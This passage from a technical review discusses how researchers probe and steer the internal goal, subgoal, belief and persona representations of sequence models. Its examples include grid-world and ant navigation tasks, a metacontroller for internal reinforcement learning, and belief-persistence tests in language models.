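Langosco and colleagues also give a formal criterion for goal-directedness, which they computed for a small grid. They compare the probability of a trajectory under a mixture of agents, each seeking one of the accessible squares, with its probability under a mixture of arbitrary policies. For a policy that walked to where the goal used to be, −log p was 14.1 under the agents and 30 under the arbitrary policies, so it was almost certainly pursuing some goal, though the wrong one. For a policy that got stuck when started from a new place, the values were 72 and 69, giving only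 a 7% probability that it was goal-directed. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, where experimenters have to count the runs that reach neither outcome.

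## Finding goal variables inside models trained only to predict the next action

Like the CoinRun agents, most sequence models have no z that anyone can set. A model that only predicts the next action may still form an internal estimate of where the demonstrator is heading. Researchers look for this estimate in the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute to make a prediction.

### Why prediction calls for a belief about the goal

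The best prediction of the next action is an average of the predictions for each possible goal, weighted by the probability of that goal given the history. A network can therefore lower its loss by computing these weights or something equivalent.

Suppose that 80% of the walkers bound for the red door start with the left foot, and 80% of those bound for the blue door start with the right. A left foot at step one then raises the probability of the red door from 0.5 to 0.8. This doesn't change the predictions for steps two to four, when everyone walks straight ahead, but using it lowers the average loss at step five from 0.693 to 0.500 nats. A recurrent network has to keep this information in its hidden state through steps two to four. A transformer can attend directly to step one when predicting step five, so its activations at step three may not contain an estimate of which door the walker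 is heading for.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for such beliefs in small transformers. (The residual stream is the vector that each layer receives and adds to.) They trained the models on sequences from random processes with known hidden states, so they could calculate the exact belief after every sequence. For a process with three hidden states, a linear map from the last layer's activations closely recovered the beliefs, including their fractal pattern. When they shuffled the pairing of beliefs and sequences, the pattern disappeared.

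A second process resembles steps two to four of the walk, because many of its 36 possible beliefs imply the same prediction for the next symbol. Shai and colleagues could recover these beliefs from all the layers together, but not from the last layer alone. Distances between the recovered points matched distances between the true beliefs (R² of 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-symbol predictions (0.31). The transformers therefore kept distinctions that mattered only for later symbols. In these experiments, the researchers read activations but did not change them.

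### A latent variable is not an activation

In statistics, a latent variable is part of a hypothesis about how the data arose. The walker's goal is one such variable, and it has a definite value from the first step. A trained network computes its activations from the history, so they can't contain more information about the goal than the history does. At step three, the walker already wants the red door, but the history supports only a probability of 0.8 for that goal. Researchers can therefore find at most a probabilistic estimate of the demonstrator's goal in a next-action predictor.

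When the model generates a walk itself, there is no demonstrator whose goal it could have a belief about. An ordinary sequence model picks its turn at random at step five. If it turns left, its history looks like that of someone heading for the red door. A probe would then output "red", but this apparent goal is a result of the turn and didn't cause it.

Calling an activation a goal variable requires evidence that it carries information about the goal, that later layers use this information, and that changing the activation redirects the behaviour that follows.

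### Tasks with hidden subgoals

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, looked for all three. They used two navigation tasks in which an agent has to visit coloured cells in a set order, and stepping on a wrong colour ends the episode.

| | Grid world | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | 7 × 7 cells, 8 colours, 4 walls | 4 × 4 cells, 4 colours, 1 wall |
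| Action | One of four directions | Torques on the eight joints of a four-legged robot |
| Subgoal | A fixed pair of colours, in order | One colour |
| Training tasks | 16 sequences of three subgoals | 16 sequences of three subgoals |
| Test task | Six subgoals | Four subgoals |
| Model | Transformer | Recurrent state-space model |

None of the subgoal transitions in the two test tasks occur in the training tasks. For example, the grid-world test goes from colours 0 and 1 to colours 2 and 3, but in training, colours 0 and 1 are always followed by 4 and 5 or by 6 and 7.

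The models learned from recordings of expert agents, without rewards, task descriptions or subgoal labels. They were trained mainly to predict the next action, with a second loss for predicting the next observation. In the grid world, a small weight on this second loss helped in later experiments.

The positions of the colours and walls change at random between episodes, so "go to blue" requires different movements in each layout. These recordings can therefore be used to separate two interpretations that the two-door recordings can't.

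### Reading subgoals and setting them

Kobayashi and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the current subgoal from the grid-world transformer's activations. As an agent moved and its destination became clearer, the probes assigned a higher probability to the correct subgoal. Accuracy was about 30% in the early layers, compared with 25% for guessing among the four pairs. It jumped to about 50% around the middle of the network and stayed well above the early layers' level through to the output, although it declined somewhat in the last layers of models trained for more than 100,000 steps.

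An accuracy of 50% is modest. Once an agent has stepped on the first colour of a pair, it must go to the second, and in training only two other pairs can follow each pair. If all six legs of a walk are equally long, someone who kept track of the colours visited, and guessed whenever more than one colour could come next, would be right about 71% of the time. The probes seem to recover only part of the information available from the history.

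To test control, they froze the model and inserted a linear controller between two of its layers. With $e_t$ for the activation vector at step t and g for the subgoal,

$$e_t\leftarrow e_t+U^{(g)}e_t .$$

Each subgoal has its own matrix U, trained on expert trajectories, this time with subgoal labels, to improve the model's predictions of the expert's actions. On the test tasks, the matrices were switched on in the right order, and the true subgoal at each step determined when to change from one to the next.

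The models completed the longer, recombined tasks at a high rate when the controllers were near the middle of the network. Control worked less well in earlier and later layers, although a probe can read the subgoal from mid-depth all the way to the last layer.

Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the model converts a subgoal into single actions over several layers, which would explain why intervening near the output does little. Few layers remain there to work out a route to the blue cell, so the controller would have to do much of that itself, and a linear map is poorly suited to it. The last layer may still contain the subgoal after the model has finished using it, so a researcher who chose where to intervene by probe accuracy alone could easily pick a layer where intervention has little effect.

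### The metacontroller

The controllers above need labels in training and an experimenter to switch them on. Kobayashi and colleagues then built a second network, the metacontroller, which learns without labels both what to set and when. Training works as follows:

1. The frozen model processes a recorded trajectory, which gives a sequence of activations at its middle layer.
2. A *sequence embedder* compresses the activations from the whole trajectory, including the future, into 32 numbers.
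3. At each step, the *encoder* receives these numbers, the current activation and a summary of the past. It outputs a Gaussian over controller codes, each a vector of eight numbers, and a draw from it gives a proposed code $\tilde z_t$.
4. A *switching unit* outputs a gate $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1. It receives the current activation, the summary of the past and the previous code, but not the future.
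5. The gate mixes the proposal with the previous code: $z_t=\beta_t\tilde z_t+(1-\beta_t)z_{t-1}$. A gate of 0 keeps the old code, and a gate of 1 replaces it.
6. A *decoder* turns $z_t$ into a matrix $U_t$, which changes the activation as before. The model's remaining layers then predict the action.

The loss at each step is

$$-\log p(a_t\mid o_{1:t},z_{1:t})+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal N(\mu_t,\Sigma_t)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big),$$

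where $\mu_t$ and $\Sigma_t$ are the encoder's outputs and α has the role of the earlier β. The encoder sees the future, as usual, but the switching unit has to do without it because the agent will need the gate when acting.

The KL term indirectly discourages switching, although the loss contains no explicit penalty for it. While the gate is closed, the model discards the proposal, so the encoder can output the prior, which makes the KL term zero at that step. Specifying one of four equally common subgoals takes log 4 ≈ 1.386 nats. Sending it once and holding it for eight steps adds 1.386 nats to the KL term, while sending it again at every step adds 11.09.

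In both tasks, the trained gate stayed near 0 for long stretches and jumped towards 1 when the demonstrator's subgoal changed. Kobayashi and colleagues call the resulting division into segments essentially perfect.

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested whether the codes carry over to new scenes. They ran the ant with randomly drawn codes, collected those that were active when it reached a given colour, and used them in new layouts. Imposing a "go to blue" code at step 30 raised the rate of reaching the intended colour from 23% to 36%. For a change of subgoal that never occurred in training, the rate rose from 10% to 24%. In some runs, the ant turned back from another colour, which the near-optimal demonstrations rarely show. The codes influence the destination, but most attempts still failed. The researchers point out that the codes came from a noisy sampling process.

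### Frozen and jointly trained models

The metacontroller found the subgoals only when the base model was frozen. To show this, Kobayashi and colleagues trained many metacontrollers with values of α from 0 to 1 and plotted the *distortion* (the loss from predicting actions) and the *rate* (the KL term) for each. Lowering α generally lowers the distortion and raises the rate.

With the base model frozen, the rate-distortion curve has a gap just below the solutions whose switches match the subgoals. Solutions on the other side of the gap have a slightly lower rate but much higher distortion. Suppose the matching solution has 0.5 nats more rate and 2 nats less distortion than the solution across the gap. Its total loss is then lower at any α below 2/0.5 = 4. Because a small increase in rate reduces distortion so much, the matching solution is the best one over a wide range of α.

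When they trained the base model and metacontroller together, the gap disappeared. For most values of α, the gate opened once, at the very beginning, and never again. Kobayashi and colleagues call this solution degenerate, but such a code needn't be empty. It may specify the whole task. If the 16 grid-world tasks are equally common, the two ways of coding them have the following minimum costs:

| What the codes specify | Switches | Lowest possible KL cost (nats) |
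|---|---|---|
| The whole task, at the start | 1 | log 16 ≈ 2.77 |
| One subgoal at a time, with the same meaning everywhere | 3 | 3 × log 4 ≈ 4.16 |

Training may favor a single code for a whole task when the base model can learn to unpack that code. A frozen model can't learn this, but its later layers already turn something like a subgoal into actions, so supplying one subgoal at a time is easier. A code for one of the 16 training tasks is also of little use for a test task that isn't among them.

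Joint training started from random weights in the grid world but from the pretrained model in the ant task, where it still lost the match with the subgoals, so pretraining alone did not preserve the structure.

The controller codes also make reinforcement learning easier. In "internal RL", a new policy replaces the encoder and chooses a code whenever the gate opens, while everything else stays fixed. The agent gets a reward of 1 only for completing the whole test task. If every code works perfectly, picking six grid-world subgoals at random gives the right sequence once in 4⁶ = 4,096 attempts. Sampling single actions from the pretrained model succeeded about once in a million attempts. Internal RL reached a high success rate in both tasks. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single actions failed within a million episodes, as did versions with a jointly trained base model or with a gate that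 was always open. The always-open version started with a fairly high success rate but didn't improve, which suggests that holding a code helps the agent learn which choices earned the reward.

### How far the result goes

The tasks are small, and the experimenters built them from a few discrete subgoals, so they knew what to look for. The recordings show little besides the pursuit of one subgoal after another, and human behaviour seldom divides so neatly. Kobayashi and colleagues themselves say that the advantage of internal RL should be interpreted with care because the setup is controlled.

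The controllers may add behaviour to the model as well as reveal what it has already learned. Training them required further expert trajectories, and each ant controller is a 256 × 256 matrix, which has 65,536 numbers. The metacontroller learned better codes from cleaner demonstrations, so the ant demonstrations recorded the expert's average action at each step instead of a randomly sampled one.

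The controllers generalised better when the base model had trained for longer, and their success depended on the layer. Both results suggest that the controllers rely on something the base model has learned. A stronger control would be to train the same controllers in a network with random weights, or in one trained on aimless walks with no subgoals. If they failed there, their success in the original model would likely be due to what that model had learned about subgoals.

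The evidence on switching is also partly informal. Kobayashi and colleagues judged by hand whether switches matched the subgoals. Each rate–distortion comparison used one pretrained model, with ten metacontrollers for each value of α. Scoring the timing of switches across many base models would be more convincing.

### Beliefs in language models

Language models also learn from sequences with unrecorded causes, such as who is writing and why. In *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition*, Ray, Riechers and Shai study a simple case in which one of several generators produces the whole sequence. A linear map from a transformer's activations shows how the evidence for each generator grows and shrinks as the sequence continues. The generator's identity is a trajectory latent because it stays fixed throughout the sequence, but these transformers were trained on synthetic data.

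Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, gave ordinary pretrained language models long strings of symbols from processes whose hidden state changes over time. In Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers, a linear probe with enough dimensions recovered the correct belief about the hidden state almost perfectly from layer 1 onwards.

To test whether Qwen3-1.7B uses this belief, they replaced the activation at the latest position with one from a different string and checked whether the next prediction matched the other string's belief. In later layers it did, even when they changed only the few directions that the probe relies on. In layers 0 to 2, for processes that require evidence from a long context, even replacing the whole activation didn't work, possibly because later layers can still attend to the original string and rebuild its belief. In another model,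 OLMo-2-1B, a probe recovered the belief well, but replacing activations failed at every layer. The layers that were easy to read but hard to control were the late ones in Kobayashi and colleagues' models and the early ones in Qwen3-1.7B, so there is no general rule about which depth to choose.

Further training can also make a model stop using information that it still encodes. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to predict sequences that depend on two hidden variables, then trained them to choose actions for which only one of the variables matters. They tested whether decisions still depended on the other variable by swapping histories that differed only in the evidence about it. After supervised fine-tuning, a probe recovered the part of this variable relevant to the next symbol 98% as well as before, but the effect of a swap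 on decisions had fallen to 15% of its original size. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the original model earned the same reward and left the effect intact. A probe for a goal can therefore keep working after the model has stopped acting on the goal.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) studies a case closer to goals, a user's preferences among flights. It uses probes to read a model's belief about these preferences. Errors in the decoded belief had no significant relation to errors in the model's choices. The paper concludes that probes can't settle whether the belief causes the choices. It doesn't rule out that the belief matters, because a correct belief can still produce an uncertain choice when the flights are about equally good.

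In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) studied a language model's beliefs about stories by asking it after each sentence how happy, sad or frightening the story was, on a scale from 0 to 10. Linear probes on the activations for the story text predicted these ratings in new stories. Adding a happiness vector to the activations moved the ratings towards happiness as the story went on, and also moved the ratings of related emotions. The probes predict the model's answers, which may differ from what it relies on when continuing the story.

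Moving activations in a straight line can also fail to change a model's behavior as intended, even when the model has the variable being tested. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) finds that a language model's beliefs about the mean and spread of a series of numbers lie on curved surfaces in activation space. Moving in a straight line between two points on such a surface can produce activations that correspond to no ordinary belief.

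### Personas as hidden variables

A persona, such as a selfish or a helpful character, can shape a whole conversation in the way that a goal shapes a walk. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat it as a latent variable c. They build on a proposal by Xie and colleagues that in-context learning, in which a model adapts to examples in its prompt, is a form of Bayesian inference. The log odds of a persona c against its absence c′, given examples x, are

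$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)}=\log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')}+\log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')} .$$

In this account, examples change the second term and steering changes the first. Steering adds a vector to the activations, and this vector is the difference between the average activations for two contrasting sets of prompts.

Researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of a persona's answers, such as a psychopath's, and steered it at different strengths. They fitted a formula with one term for the examples, in which each additional example counts for less, and one for the steering. Its predictions at strengths left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's answers. The formula explains why small changes can have sudden effects. A change that multiplies the odds by nine raises a probability of 0.1 to 0.5, but raises 0.99 only to 0.999. The fit is evidence about how examples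 and steering combine, though other computations could produce the same answers.

Most persona vectors are averages of this kind. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) describes the procedure for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B. Another model rates responses for altruism from 0 to 100, and the vector is the average activation for altruistic responses minus the average for the others. Anything else that differs between the two groups, such as length or tone, will also affect the vector. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), people use such vectors to monitor, strengthen or suppress a trait.

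A persona, unlike a trajectory latent, can change within one conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the default character of chat models to a single direction in activation space. Some prompts push a model away from the assistant end of this direction, and some kinds of ordinary conversation make it drift away from it.

The direction also depends on the language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compares persona vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions. The average similarity to the English vector was 0.918 for languages with plentiful training data and 0.713 for those with little, or angles of about 23 and 45 degrees. Noisier estimates may explain part of this difference, because two ways of finding the direction within the same language also agreed less when training data were scarce (0.596,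 compared with 0.771 when they were plentiful).

### Whether a changed belief lasts

An intervention can produce the right answer immediately without installing a lasting belief. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hidden APIs in Language Models* that internal states with the same current answer can respond differently to later inputs. They therefore compare how states respond to the same later inputs.

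In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to beliefs about a biased coin. They computed a vector from the difference between a model's activations after records of flips with 75% heads and after records with 25% heads. Adding the vector once, at the end of a record, changed the model's prediction about as much as a real difference between records would. They then showed the model sixteen new flips and measured how much of the change remained.

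| Model | Left of the difference between real records | Left of the added difference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.42 | At most 0.12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.43 | At most 0.24 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.29 | 0.40 |

An exact Bayesian observer who had seen sixteen flips before the new ones would keep 0.53 of the added belief. In the two smaller models, the new flips removed most of it. A neutral passage of the same length left the added belief in place, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. The proposed explanation is that these models recompute the belief from the text each time, and the text contains no flips to support the added belief. Adding the vector at every position instead gives a constant push that evidence doesn't remove, as in Bigelow and Wurgaft's formula.

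The added belief lasted about as well as a natural one in Qwen3.8-27B. This may be because three-quarters of the model's layers carry a recurrent state forward instead of looking back at the text, but the model is also from a newer generation than the other two. The equivalent test for a goal in a walking model would be to set the goal to "red door" once, let the walker take several more steps, and check whether it still goes around an obstacle to reach that door.
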